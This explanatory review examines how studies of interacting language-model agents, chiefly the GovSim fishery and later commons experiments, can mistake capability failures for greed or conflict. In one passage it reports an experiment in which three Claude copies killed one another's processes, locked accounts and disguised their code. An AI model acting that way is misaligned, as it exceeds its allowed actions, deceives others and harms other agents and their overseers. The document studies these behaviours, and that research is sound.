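# Capability failures mistaken for conflict in studies of interacting language-model agents

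## How can a failure of ability look like a conflict?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions as well as writing text. The software around the model, called the harness, describes the situation to it in words and turns its answer into a move. Researchers often have several agents play games with one another because games have fixed rules and scores, and the results might hint at how agents will treat each other when people use them to trade or to share computers. Greedy or dishonest agents can make a game end badly, but so can an agent that misunderstands the rules or gets a sum wrong, and observers may mistake its error for greed or dishonesty.

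The confusion arises mostly in three settings. One is a commons game, such as those in the 2024 GovSim simulations, where several agents draw on a shared resource, such as fish in a lake, that regrows if they leave enough of it. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) describes runs in which cooperative agents sustained a shared resource for all 12 rounds, while uncooperative behaviour could make it collapse within one to seven. The researchers knew why it collapsed because they had deliberately made those agents uncooperative, but someone who saw only the collapse would not know the cause.

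In negotiation experiments, agents exchange offers over a price or a division of goods, and each has private instructions about what its side needs. If they reject terms that both should have preferred to no deal, they look stubborn in the transcript, but one of them may have miscalculated what an offer was worth.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command the European powers before the First World War. They make promises in private messages and then write orders that take effect at the same time, and no rule obliges anyone to keep a promise. When an army doesn't go where its player said it would, this looks like treachery, but the player may have written the wrong province in the order by mistake.

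### Ability, disposition and conflict

A capability failure is a bad outcome that occurs because an agent could not work out or carry out the action that would have served its goal or instructions. Conflict is a bad outcome that at least one agent produces by knowingly putting its own aim above the joint one. A cooperative disposition is an agent's tendency to choose actions that benefit others or the group when it understands the options and can carry them out. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. It separates cooperativeness from pure altruism as well, because others can exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally. An agent's refusal to help an exploiter is therefore poor evidence of an uncooperative disposition.

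Other writers use "conflict" more broadly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a failure to cooperate miscoordination when the agents have the same goal and conflict when their goals differ. By that definition, a buyer and a seller who miss a good deal because one of them cannot subtract are in conflict, since they want different things. (A footnote does set apart risks that come from agents' general incompetence.) *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts misinterpreted messages and faulty handoffs under miscoordination between cooperating agents. This is sensible, but it helps only someone who already knows that the agents were trying to cooperate.

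An observer cannot work out what an agent wants from its moves alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function *R*, which scores actions by how much the agent wants them, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour.

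Preferring the simplest explanation does not help much either. Reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description hardly any longer. So an agent that hoards may be good at getting what it wants, or it may want to give and be very bad at it. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about how a machine might infer human preferences, but nothing in their proof requires the agent to be human.

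### Forty units promised, four sent

In an invented example, two agents run neighbouring farms in a simulation. Agent A has grain to spare, and in round 3 it promises agent B 40 units. In round 4 the log contains the entry "A to B: 4 units", and B's farm fails. At least five different sequences of events could explain this record.

- A misread a rule. It believes that the order form counts crates of ten, so it enters 4 and thinks it has sent 40.
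- A made an arithmetic slip. It plans its loads by weight, at 25 kilograms a unit, and when it converts 1,000 kilograms back into units it loses a zero and gets 4.
- A lost the record of the promise. The harness shortens old messages to save space, the promise has dropped out, and A sends 4 units as a friendly gesture.
- The harness misread A's answer. A wrote that it was sending 4 loads of 10 units each, and the harness kept the first number it found.
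- A broke its promise deliberately. It remembered the 40, understood the form, and kept 36 units for itself.

Four further observations would distinguish between these possibilities. A researcher can look up the text A received and the answer it actually wrote. The researcher can also check A's comprehension by asking a question with a known answer, such as what B receives if A enters 4, and can rerun the turn after giving A a calculator.

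| What happened | A's written answer | Promise in the text A received? | "If you enter 4, B receives…" | Rerun with a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread rule | 4 | yes | 40 units | 4 |
| Arithmetic slip | 4 | yes | 4 units | 40 |
| Lost record | 4 | no | 4 units | 4 |
| Misread answer | 4 loads of 10 | yes | 4 units | 4 |
| Deliberate breach | 4 | yes | 4 units | 4 |

Any two rows differ in at least one column, so any two explanations can be told apart. For example, asking the question about entering 4 distinguishes the misread rule from the arithmetic slip, and reading what A had in front of it distinguishes the lost record from the breach. Each innocent explanation has a result that identifies it, but the breach, in the bottom row, can be identified only by ruling out the others. A fifth innocent explanation that nobody thought to check would therefore be mistaken for a breach.

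Direct evidence of intent would be better, and it is sometimes available because many language models write out their reasoning before they act. If A wrote "I will keep 36 and hope B does not notice", that would be strong but not quite conclusive evidence, since a model's written reasoning may rationalise a choice rather than determine it.

Repeating the turn can sometimes help distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran models on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into bias, which recurs across runs, and variance, which differs between them (error = bias² + variance). If A sends 40 units in most reruns and 4 in a few, a slip is the more likely explanation. But A may well send 4 every time if it has misread a rule, and it would do the same if it had a settled policy of cheating. Hägele and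 colleagues describe failures in which bias dominates as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, which fits an agent that cheats but not one that misread the rule. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) contains the same caution, that consistent failure may reflect limited capability. Its researchers also decode the agent's beliefs about its surroundings from the model's internal activations. In A's case, this might reveal a false belief about crates.

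These extra observations do not fully avoid the problem the theorem identifies, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's behaviour in every situation, including its answers to comprehension questions. The observations are informative only if we also assume that an agent which answers correctly when asked understood when it moved, or that it can use in a game the arithmetic it can do outside the game. Such assumptions are usually reasonable. Economists needed similar ones when they asked whether human players who give money away do so from kindness or confusion.

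### The counterfactual test

A researcher can test a candidate explanation by changing either the agent's ability or its aims and seeing whether the bad outcome goes away. The first test makes the agent more able but keeps its aims the same, and the second changes its aims but keeps its ability the same. In the arithmetic slip, a calculator would get B its 40 units, while more goodwill would not help because A already meant to send 40. In the breach, B would get its grain if A's aims changed, but not if A were only given a calculator.

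A false belief and self-regard can together cause a shortfall that removing either one would have prevented. Suppose A wrongly believes that its own farm will starve if it sends more than 4 units, and also cares more about its own farm than about B's. A would send 40 units if it learned that it could spare them, or if it kept the false belief but cared more about B.

*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) explains that a heart attack doctors could have prevented by treating high blood pressure might also have been preventable by lowering cholesterol. If epidemiologists calculate the share of cases due to each cause separately, the shares will usually add up to more than 100 per cent. Likewise, the percentages of agents' failures due to incompetence and to selfishness may not add up to 100.

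Both answers can also be no, even when both faults are real. If A intends to keep the grain and the harness would garble an honest answer, repairing only one fault still leaves B with 4 units.

Levine's point that a counterfactual has a definite meaning only once the intervention is specified also applies here. "If A had been more able" could mean giving A a calculator, a clearer order form or a longer memory, or replacing it with a newer model, and these might not have the same result. Using a newer model isolates ability least well, because its training may have changed its dispositions as well as its skill. A calculator is less likely to change A's dispositions.

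### Agents that pursue goals poorly

Asking about an agent's aims assumes that it has aims and acts on them with some consistency. Cecilia Elena Tilli doubts that many current agents do, both in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* and in a 2026 workshop version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*. If an experiment depends on agents pursuing different goals, and the agents are not competent at doing so, then what researchers record as "cooperation" or "defection" may reflect no strategic intention. An agent that keeps 36 units of grain might have no plans for them. Tilli worries more about the opposite error, in which agents look peaceful because they are too inept to exploit one another, and developers may be reassured by behavior that will change when the agents improve.

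Tilli thinks more elaborate games may not solve the problem, because harder games make it more difficult to distinguish cooperativeness from general reasoning skill. Simple games are also unreliable tests, because the Prisoner's Dilemma probably appears many times in models' training data, and rewording a game without changing its structure can change how models play. Tilli would rather study agents' properties one at a time, such as whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off, and use whole games to check the resulting predictions.

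How weakly an agent pursues a goal is something researchers can measure. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

Researchers test an agent's component skills separately to estimate the score it would earn by using them fully. If random play earns 10 points, full use of the agent's skills would earn 30, and the agent earns 20, its goal-directedness is 0.5. An agent with poor skills can still have a goal-directedness of 1 if it does as well as those skills permit. In tests in March and April 2025, on models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most scored below 1. When asked only to estimate the height of a toy block from noisy measurements, they measured it repeatedly. When the same job was one step in building a tower,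 they took fewer measurements and got worse estimates. This failure fits neither inability nor conflict, because the models had the ability and no apparent rival aim.

Tilli's premise may not hold for newer agents. The essay supports it with a paper from 2024, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar verdict from studies dated 2024 and 2025: interacting agents could reason about self-interest but failed to turn that reasoning into an advantage. More recent agents can pursue goals forcefully. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at the start none of them knew about the others. Over four hours they killed one another's processes, locked accounts and disguised their own code. They quickly assumed that the others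 were obstructing them on purpose, when the others merely had incompatible instructions. The premise therefore now needs to be checked for each model and task, and without that check, an experiment's "defections" remain open to Tilli's objection.

### What rides on the answer

Clearer rules, better tools and a more careful harness can fix a capability failure, but a bad disposition requires changed incentives or further training. Applying the wrong fix wastes effort at best. For example, giving a calculator to an agent that intends to keep the grain would only help it work out how much to keep.

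*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 ways in which agents fail one another and matches each to the layer where a repair would work most directly. In one, an agent concludes that it lacks a capability it actually has, because the system blocked one route to a tool. This would look to its partner like a refusal to help, but the suggested repair is to the harness, and training the agent to be more generous would not fix it. Anthropic describes the reverse situation, in which every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources of information have their own incentives but lacked the disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting.

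Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tried both kinds of repair on the same models, most of them from 2025. Ten copies of a model needed pieces of information from one another to complete tasks. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. One repair told the agents explicitly to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks at once. The other paid the sender a bonus, worth a tenth of a task, for each piece it shared. Without either repair, OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent as many tasks as a perfect scripted player. The explicit steps raised the number it completed by 83 per cent, and the bonus raised it by 191 per cent.

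Yadav and colleagues class o3 as limited by cooperation, and the larger effect of the bonus fits that. But the explicit steps also helped, as one would expect if the answers to both counterfactual questions were yes. This reading is uncertain because one of the steps was an order to send information, which may affect willingness as much as know-how. GPT-5-mini is even harder to classify. It gained 99 per cent from the steps and 75 per cent from the bonus, and Yadav and colleagues count it among the cooperation failures when they analyse the causes but among the models limited by competence when they discuss the repairs.

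## Why do shared resources collapse when language models manage them?

In the GovSim simulations, most groups of agents used up the resource they shared, and the reason is still open to argument. Piatti, Jin and colleagues built GovSim to test whether language-model agents could live off a common resource without destroying it (*Cooperate or Collapse*, 2024). In their abstract, they attribute most of the failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of taking too much. In the main text, they say only that this "may" be the cause. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) repeats the stronger claim. If that claim is right, those collapses were capability failures, and it is a mistake to attribute them to greed.

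### The lake and its arithmetic

Five agents (John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke) fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately chooses a catch, and the harness removes all five catches at once. If the agents request more than the lake holds, the harness divides the available fish among them at random, one ton at a time. It then announces what everyone caught and lets the agents talk. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The lake collapses for good if the stock falls below 5 tons, and the game lasts at most 12 months. Each ton of fish earns an agent $1,000. Each agent's assigned goal is to optimise its income over many months, with no instruction to be fair or to look after the group.

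The sustainability threshold is the most that the group can take in one month without leaving less for the next. If the lake holds *h* tons and the group takes *x*, next month's stock will be 2(*h* − *x*), which is at least *h* only if *x* is no more than *h*/2. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent, which gives each agent 120 tons over 12 months. If each agent takes 20 tons in the first month instead, the lake is emptied and each agent's total catch is 20 tons.

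Small mistakes grow quickly because each month's doubling also doubles the shortfall. If each agent takes 11 tons a month, the lake holds 100 tons in the first month, 90 in the second, 70 in the third and 30 in the fourth, when the agents empty it. If the group takes *e* tons too many every month, the lake is 2*e* tons short after one month, 6*e* after two and 14*e* after three.

A selfish agent has a reason to overfish a little. If it takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each, the lake regrows to 80, and the group can restore it the next month by taking 6 tons each. Over the two months, the overfisher catches 26 tons instead of 20, and each of the others catches 16. But even a selfish agent catches less in the long run by emptying the lake, provided the others hold back. It would get the 60 tons they leave, but taking 10 a month would give it 120 by the end of the year. Taking everything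 makes sense only if it expects the others to do the same.

The agents choose their first catch before they have said anything to one another. In most experiments they are copies of one model with almost identical instructions, so the first month is close to one decision made five times. If every agent takes 20 tons, the fishery collapses before they can negotiate, make promises or punish anyone, so the collapse is little evidence of how they treat each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a later version of the fishery that opens with a round of discussion in which nobody can fish.

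### What the models of 2024 did

Piatti and colleagues used self-play, meaning that every agent in a group was a copy of the same model. They report testing 15 models, though their tables list 16, from small open ones such as Llama-2-7B up to GPT-4o. They also ran the game with two other stories and the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many flocks to put on a common pasture. In the other, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make beside a river that each pallet pollutes. Each model played each of the three stories five times, and only five models ever got through all 12 months.

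| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 47% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 7% |

Several of the others, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, lost every resource in the first month.

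Simple greed does not easily explain the differences between the stories. Claude 3 Opus sustained the pasture in four runs out of five but ruined the river in the first month of every run, although the arithmetic was the same. A greedy agent would probably have overused both. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the pasture and the river are harder than the fishery because an agent has to track two quantities, such as sheep and grass, instead of only fish. That would make the difference one of capability. The story may also change what the model treats as acceptable, since factory owners in its training data may not show much restraint.

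A lack of conversation does not explain the lost lakes either. Piatti and colleagues reran the simulation with four of the better models without letting the agents talk (an ablation). The share of catches above the sustainable level rose by about 22 percentage points. But survival fell by only about a month on average, which could easily be chance, and in the fishery it did not fall for any of the four models. Talk seems to have mattered more in the harder stories. GPT-4o's groups kept the river usable for 9.2 months when they could talk and 2.4 months when they could not. Agents that could talk mostly negotiated and shared information. Only about 1 per cent of what they said was excuses or punishment, the kinds of remark one would expect in a quarrel.

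In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents played for three months before a deliberately selfish newcomer joined, described in its instructions as not caring whether any fish were left in future. The survival rate across the three stories fell from 53 to 33 per cent, but every group in the fishery still lasted the full year. By contrast, groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents had emptied their lake in a month, even though their instructions were neutral.

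### Learners with aims built in

Nobody knows exactly what dispositions a language model has. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) avoids this problem by putting much simpler programs in the same fishery. These programs learn by trial and error, and their aims are written into their code.

In one experiment, five programs that each tried to maximise their own long-run catch asked for about 48 tons each from a full lake and emptied it in the first month. Kant-Q agents compare only outcomes in which all five take the same amount, so they cannot consider exploiting one another. When they used a shared random seed to try the same catches at the same time, they settled on 10 tons each and the lake lasted all 12 months. The lake lasted 5.4 months on average when each agent experimented separately.

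The agents that experimented separately failed because a Kant-Q agent learns only from months in which all five catches match. For a catch that no agent currently favours, the chance of a match is (*ε*/*m*)^*N*, where *ε* is the probability that an agent experiments, *m* is the number of catches it can choose from and *N* is the number of agents. With *ε* = 0.5, *m* = 8 and *N* = 5, this is about one in a million, and training lasted a million steps. The agents' design rules out exploitation, but they still overfished because they had learned almost nothing.

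Survival can also mislead, because agents can preserve a resource by barely using it. In one version, programs rewarded for the group's average catch kept the lake's fish population alive for 12 months by hardly fishing. Each caught only about two tons in the whole year.

Taking as much as possible may have been sensible for the self-interested programs, because they learned among neighbours who chose at random half the time. The programs show that either selfishness or inadequate learning can empty the lake. They cannot show why a language model overfishes, because none of them reads instructions.

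### Four tests of skill

If the language models failed because they lacked skill, the less skilled models should have lost their resources sooner. Piatti and colleagues wrote four tests, each with 150 problems per scenario, and compared each model's scores with how long its groups survived.

| Question, in its fishery version | R² with survival time |
|---|---|
| If each fisherman catches *M* tons, how many tons will there be next month? | 0.69 |
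| How many tons would you catch this month? | 0.92 |
| If all catch the same, what is the most each can take without shrinking the stock? | 0.76 |
| What is the most each can take without shrinking the stock? (nothing said about the others) | 0.82 |

An R² of 0.92 means that a straight line through the test scores accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in survival time, which is very high. When the models had to pick a catch with no group to talk to, none chose a sustainable one more than about 30 per cent of the time, averaged across the three stories. In the fishery story, GPT-4o did so 53 per cent of the time and one of the GPT-4 models 66 per cent.

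These correlations do not establish that the skills cause survival. Larger models with more training are better at most things, so a test of an unrelated skill, such as French grammar, might have predicted survival too. The same training may also have made the models more considerate, which would produce a similar correlation. The sample is also only 16 models, and 11 of them lasted less than two months on average, so the fitted lines depend heavily on the other five.

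The highest correlation is also the least informative. Asking a model how many tons it would catch is the same as asking for its first move in the game, so models that take too much when alone can be expected to take too much in the first month of a group. The question also does not show whether a model that takes too much is unable to work out a sustainable catch or unwilling to keep to one.

One of the tests may have marked correct answers as wrong. In the river story, the first question asks how polluted the river will be next month, but the published marking formula gives the percentage of the water that is still clean. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, a model that correctly answered "30 per cent polluted" would have failed because the formula gives 70. GPT-3.5 scored 91 per cent on the pasture version of this question and 6 per cent on the river version. The mismatch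 may not fully explain that gap, because GPT-4 scored 97 per cent on the river version.

Llama-3-70B is a counterexample to the theory that models overfished because they could not do the arithmetic. When told that everyone would catch the same amount, it calculated the sustainable catch correctly in at least 97 per cent of problems in every story. Yet when it chose its own catch, it stayed within that limit in at most 4 per cent of them, and its groups always collapsed in the first month. Either it failed to do the calculation when choosing or it disregarded the result. Everitt and colleagues found a similar gap in the block-measuring task, except that a fishing agent does gain something from a large catch.

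### One added sentence

A counterfactual test gives better evidence of the cause. Piatti and colleagues used universalization, an idea from moral philosophy that judges an action by what would happen if everybody did it. They added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Across the models tested, which excluded Claude 3 Opus because of its cost, average survival rose by about four months and the average catch by 29 tons per agent. In the fishery, survival rose from one month to 12 in every run for both Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku.

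The paper doesn't make clear what amount the agents saw. It defines the number as the sustainability threshold for the whole group, which is 50 tons for a full lake, and a warning about what happens if everyone takes more than 50 tons would be true but useless. The prompts in the appendix suggest the number was 10, because the river version mentions 10 widgets for each factory owner and the pasture version mentions 10 hectares of grass for each shepherd. The results also fit 10, since each GPT-4o agent in the fishery caught about 117 tons over the year with the sentence in its memory, close to the 120 tons that 10 a month would give.

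The sentence gave the agents the result of a calculation, prompted them to consider what happens if everyone acts alike, and provided all five with the same number to agree on before they had spoken. Any of these could have produced the improvement.

In the fishery, GPT-4o had been taking too little. Its groups survived every run without the sentence, but each agent caught only about 71 tons in the year. The sentence raised this to 117, and no agent overfished. A moral reminder would be unlikely to make a cautious agent fish more, so the number itself probably mattered, either because it saved the agents a calculation or because it gave them a figure to agree on. But the number was not always enough, since Llama-3-70B still ruined the pasture in the first month, although the sentence had saved it at the lake and the river. Llama-3-70B could calculate the number when asked, so for this model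 the sentence may have worked mainly by prompting it to consider the calculation.

Piatti and colleagues did not try the prompts that would separate these explanations. They could have told agents that the lake can spare 50 tons a month, without mentioning what everyone does. They could have asked what would happen if everyone took the same amount, without giving a number. Or they could have said that fishermen on this lake usually take 10 tons, which gives agents a number to agree on but no reason for it. If the first prompt worked as well as the full sentence, that would favour a capability failure. If the second did, the result would be harder to interpret, because the question might make an agent either more thoughtful or more considerate.

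### Twenty tons each

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery and obtained much the same results. They also tested models that the original had not included, such as GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Without the extra sentence, its groups emptied the lake in one month, with every agent catching exactly 20 tons. When the sentence was added, the groups lasted 12 months, every agent caught 120 tons in total, and none overfished.

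Twenty tons is a fifth of the fish in the lake. The agents may have divided all the fish fairly and forgotten that some had to be left to breed. If so, they misjudged how much there was to share and were not acting out of greed.

GPT-4o-mini's own explanations do not show whether it took too much because it misjudged the right catch or because it was selfish. Curvo and colleagues put it in groups with stronger models, and in two of the published conversations it had just taken 20 tons while the others took less. In one, another agent asked whether there was a reason for the catch, and GPT-4o-mini replied that 20 tons had seemed "a good balance" between its own catch and leaving enough for everyone. That answer describes a bad estimate, which is a capability failure. In the other, an agent began by saying that it understood the wish to maximise income, and GPT-4o-mini said it had thought the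 same catch "might help me get ahead", which sounds like selfishness. Each answer fit what the other agent had just said, which suggests that the model was finding something suitable to say.

### Taking out the trash

Curvo and colleagues also tested an inverted version of the game, which they describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. Five agents share a house that fills with trash, and each decides how much to remove, at some sacrifice to itself. If the trash reaches 100 units, the house becomes unlivable. Of the 11 models that played both games, three survived every run of the fishery and eight survived every run of the house. GPT-4o-mini was among those that survived every run only in the house.

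Most of these models did their part with the trash. A selfish agent would have left it to its housemates, because it would do all the work itself and share the benefit with four others. A fixed selfishness that the models carry from one game to the next therefore does not explain why they overfished.

But their success does not show that they understood the house game either. An agent that understood neither game and answered "20" every month would empty the lake but keep the house clean, because a large number is harmful only at the lake. Curvo and colleagues prefer a different explanation, loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They also noticed that the housemates talked about taking turns, as people do with chores, while the fishermen never did. So the story may have changed how willing the agents were to cooperate, as well as how much harm a thoughtless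 answer did.

### Mixed groups

When GPT-4o-mini shared the lake with stronger models, the outcome depended on how many copies of it there were.

| Group | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 12.0 months |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 3 | 6.3 months |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.0 month |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 1.3 months |
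| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 3.7 months |

If only one agent in the group is GPT-4o-mini, it might take 20 tons in the first month while the other four take 10 each. The lake then regrows to 80 tons, so the agents can talk and try again. In one published run of this kind, a DeepSeek-V3 agent explained that taking 10 tons each would leave 50, which would double to 100. GPT-4o-mini agreed and took 10 tons the next month. When the group had three or four GPT-4o-mini agents, the fish stock usually collapsed in the first month.

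The agent may have changed its mind because someone corrected its misunderstanding, or because it had been acting selfishly and backed down when the others noticed. The conversation gave it the calculation, the reason and the agreed number together, as the extra sentence had, but also put some social pressure on it. A message from the harness that explained the arithmetic, without a complaint from a neighbour, would have been a cleaner test.

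Groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents sustained the lake for 12 months in every run, but when a group had four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini, all three runs ended early. DeepSeek-V3 agents sustained the lake even with a GPT-4o-mini in the group. Curvo and colleagues say that the stronger agents cut their own catches when they needed to prevent a collapse, but we cannot tell from these averages why this worked for DeepSeek-V3 and not for GPT-4-turbo.

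With three runs per group, the result may partly be luck. By the usual 95 per cent interval, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30 per cent, and five out of five with a rate just under 50. The top ranking in the 2024 results is also fragile, because GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus by only eight runs to seven. Piatti and colleagues also set the models to give their most probable answer each time, so repeated runs are closer to copies than to independent trials. Such runs provide little evidence about what would happen if the wording changed, and the pasture and river results suggest that wording matters a great deal. Small samples remain common. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also describes GovSim experiments with five runs per condition.

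### GovSim in 2026

Newer models sustain shared lakes for longer, but some lakes still collapse. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, found that groups of eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, sustained an abundant lake for all 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs. Some current models still have trouble formatting a move correctly, as well as choosing its size. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a fishery experiment in which the researchers saw such formatting failures and gave every model extra training in making correctly formatted requests before the runs began.

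Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model from February 2026, in groups of agents that could not talk to each other. With ordinary prompting, the resource lasted an average of 26.5 per cent of the 12 months, or a little over three months. It lasted longest in the fishery story (46.5 per cent), followed by the pasture (21.3 per cent) and the river (11.7 per cent), which is a familiar order. The story still makes a large difference to a recent model, even though the arithmetic is the same in all three.

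They then gave each agent a general procedure for use before it acted. The agent had to state whether others had a claim on the same thing, and whether the task required the team to act together, divide something up or take turns. The procedure contains no number for the lake, but survival rose to 85.2 per cent, so this model could evidently find a workable catch once prompted to consider the right questions. Without the step about other agents' claims, survival dropped to 58.1 per cent. Yuan and colleagues explain that the agents divided up the whole pool instead of only the part that could be taken sustainably. GPT-4o-mini may have made the same mistake with its 20 tons.

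Asking agents to predict one another helped less, and one such method lowered survival to 16.4 per cent. Yuan and colleagues argue that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. If they are right, some of these collapses were closer to conflict than to incapacity, because the agents took the resource deliberately, though out of fear of being left with nothing. The successful procedure describes a team with work to divide, so it may have made the agents more willing to share as well as better at working out how much.

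## Is an agent that plans badly distinguishable from a selfish one?

An agent that takes too much from a shared resource may be impatient, meaning that it gives little weight to later rewards. Or it may have poor foresight, meaning that it fails to predict how its withdrawals will affect the resource. If the resource collapses, that is a conflict when an impatient agent knew that the others would go short later and took too much anyway, but a capability failure when the cause was poor foresight.

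Economists describe patience with a discount factor, δ. A reward one round away is worth δ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two rounds away is worth δ² times as much, and so on. An agent with a discount factor of 1 values all rounds equally, and an agent with a factor of 0 cares only about the present.

In the GovSim fishery, an agent whose four neighbours each take 10 tons a month can do the same for 12 months, or it can empty the lake at once for 60 tons. Restraint is worth 10 × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δ¹¹) tons, where δ is the agent's monthly discount factor. That is 72 tons if δ is 0.9 and 47 if it is 0.8, so emptying the lake is the better choice when δ is below about 0.86.

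A perfectly patient agent will also empty the lake if it thinks only five months ahead, because it compares 60 tons with 50. An agent that believes the lake refills however few fish are left will do the same. All three agents take 60 tons, so a researcher cannot tell them apart by their catch.

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) shows that poor foresight can look like impatience. Its agent is perfectly patient but can only guess at future rewards, and its guesses get noisier the further ahead it looks. It sensibly gives noisier guesses less weight and relies more on what such rewards are usually worth. If the variance of the noise grows linearly with time, a guess about a reward *t* rounds away gets a weight of 1/(1 + α*t*), where α is the ratio of the noise variance added per round to the variance of the true rewards. With α = 0.1, a guess about a reward ten rounds away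 gets half weight, as though the agent were impatient. Better information about the future would make this agent act more patiently but would not change an agent that really was impatient.

### Draining the reserve

The best test case so far is *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), in which four copies of one model shared an energy reserve for 24 rounds. The experiment used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, with ten runs of each model in each condition. The agents could not communicate, and the prompt told each one to maintain its own electricity service "for as long as the run lasts".

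Each agent has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus energy during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, up to 3 of which it can switch off. It can store its surplus in a private battery or contribute it to the reserve. At night it can ask the reserve for what its battery doesn't cover, and it buys any remaining shortfall from the grid at a high price. If all four agents store their whole surplus and switch nothing off, they need a total of 11 kWh a night from the reserve once their batteries' initial charge is gone.

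The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. A renewable source refills it each day by *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*), where *S* is the energy in the reserve, *K* is its capacity and *r* is the refill rate. This inflow is greatest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is full or empty. Only *r* differed between conditions. The maximum inflow was 13.75 kWh a day in the abundance condition, 11 at the threshold, and 10 and 9.17 in the two scarcity conditions.

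They measured depletion with a reserve gap, the average proportion by which the reserve fell short of half its capacity. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below half, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, abundance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap, threshold | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Gap, scarcity | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
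| Gap, greater scarcity | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |
| Requests in rounds 1–12, greater scarcity, relative to greatest inflow | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.11 |
| Average round in which the reserve ran out, greater scarcity | 19.8 | 17.0 | 14.3 |

Under greater scarcity, 29 of the 30 reserves ran out. Gemini's agents probably drained the reserve more slowly than their high request rate suggests. They asked for more than they would have needed if they had stored their whole surplus, so they may have been contributing energy by day and requesting it back at night.

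### Two benchmarks

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what an ideal planner and ideal self-interested users would do with the same reserve. The planner chooses a single policy for all four agents to give the group the best service, while the self-interested users each look after only their own. Both calculations count a kWh bought from the grid as twice as bad as a kWh switched off, and both use the true refill rule.

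At a discount factor of 0.95, the planner and the self-interested users both keep the reserve gap at zero in all four conditions. Selfishness alone does not explain the depletion, since selfish users who were patient and well informed would have preserved the reserve. Even under greater scarcity, each agent could have held the reserve at about half by cutting its use by only about half a kWh a night. Instead, the agents undermined the service they had been told to protect, and more than 93 per cent of their grid purchases came in the second half of the run.

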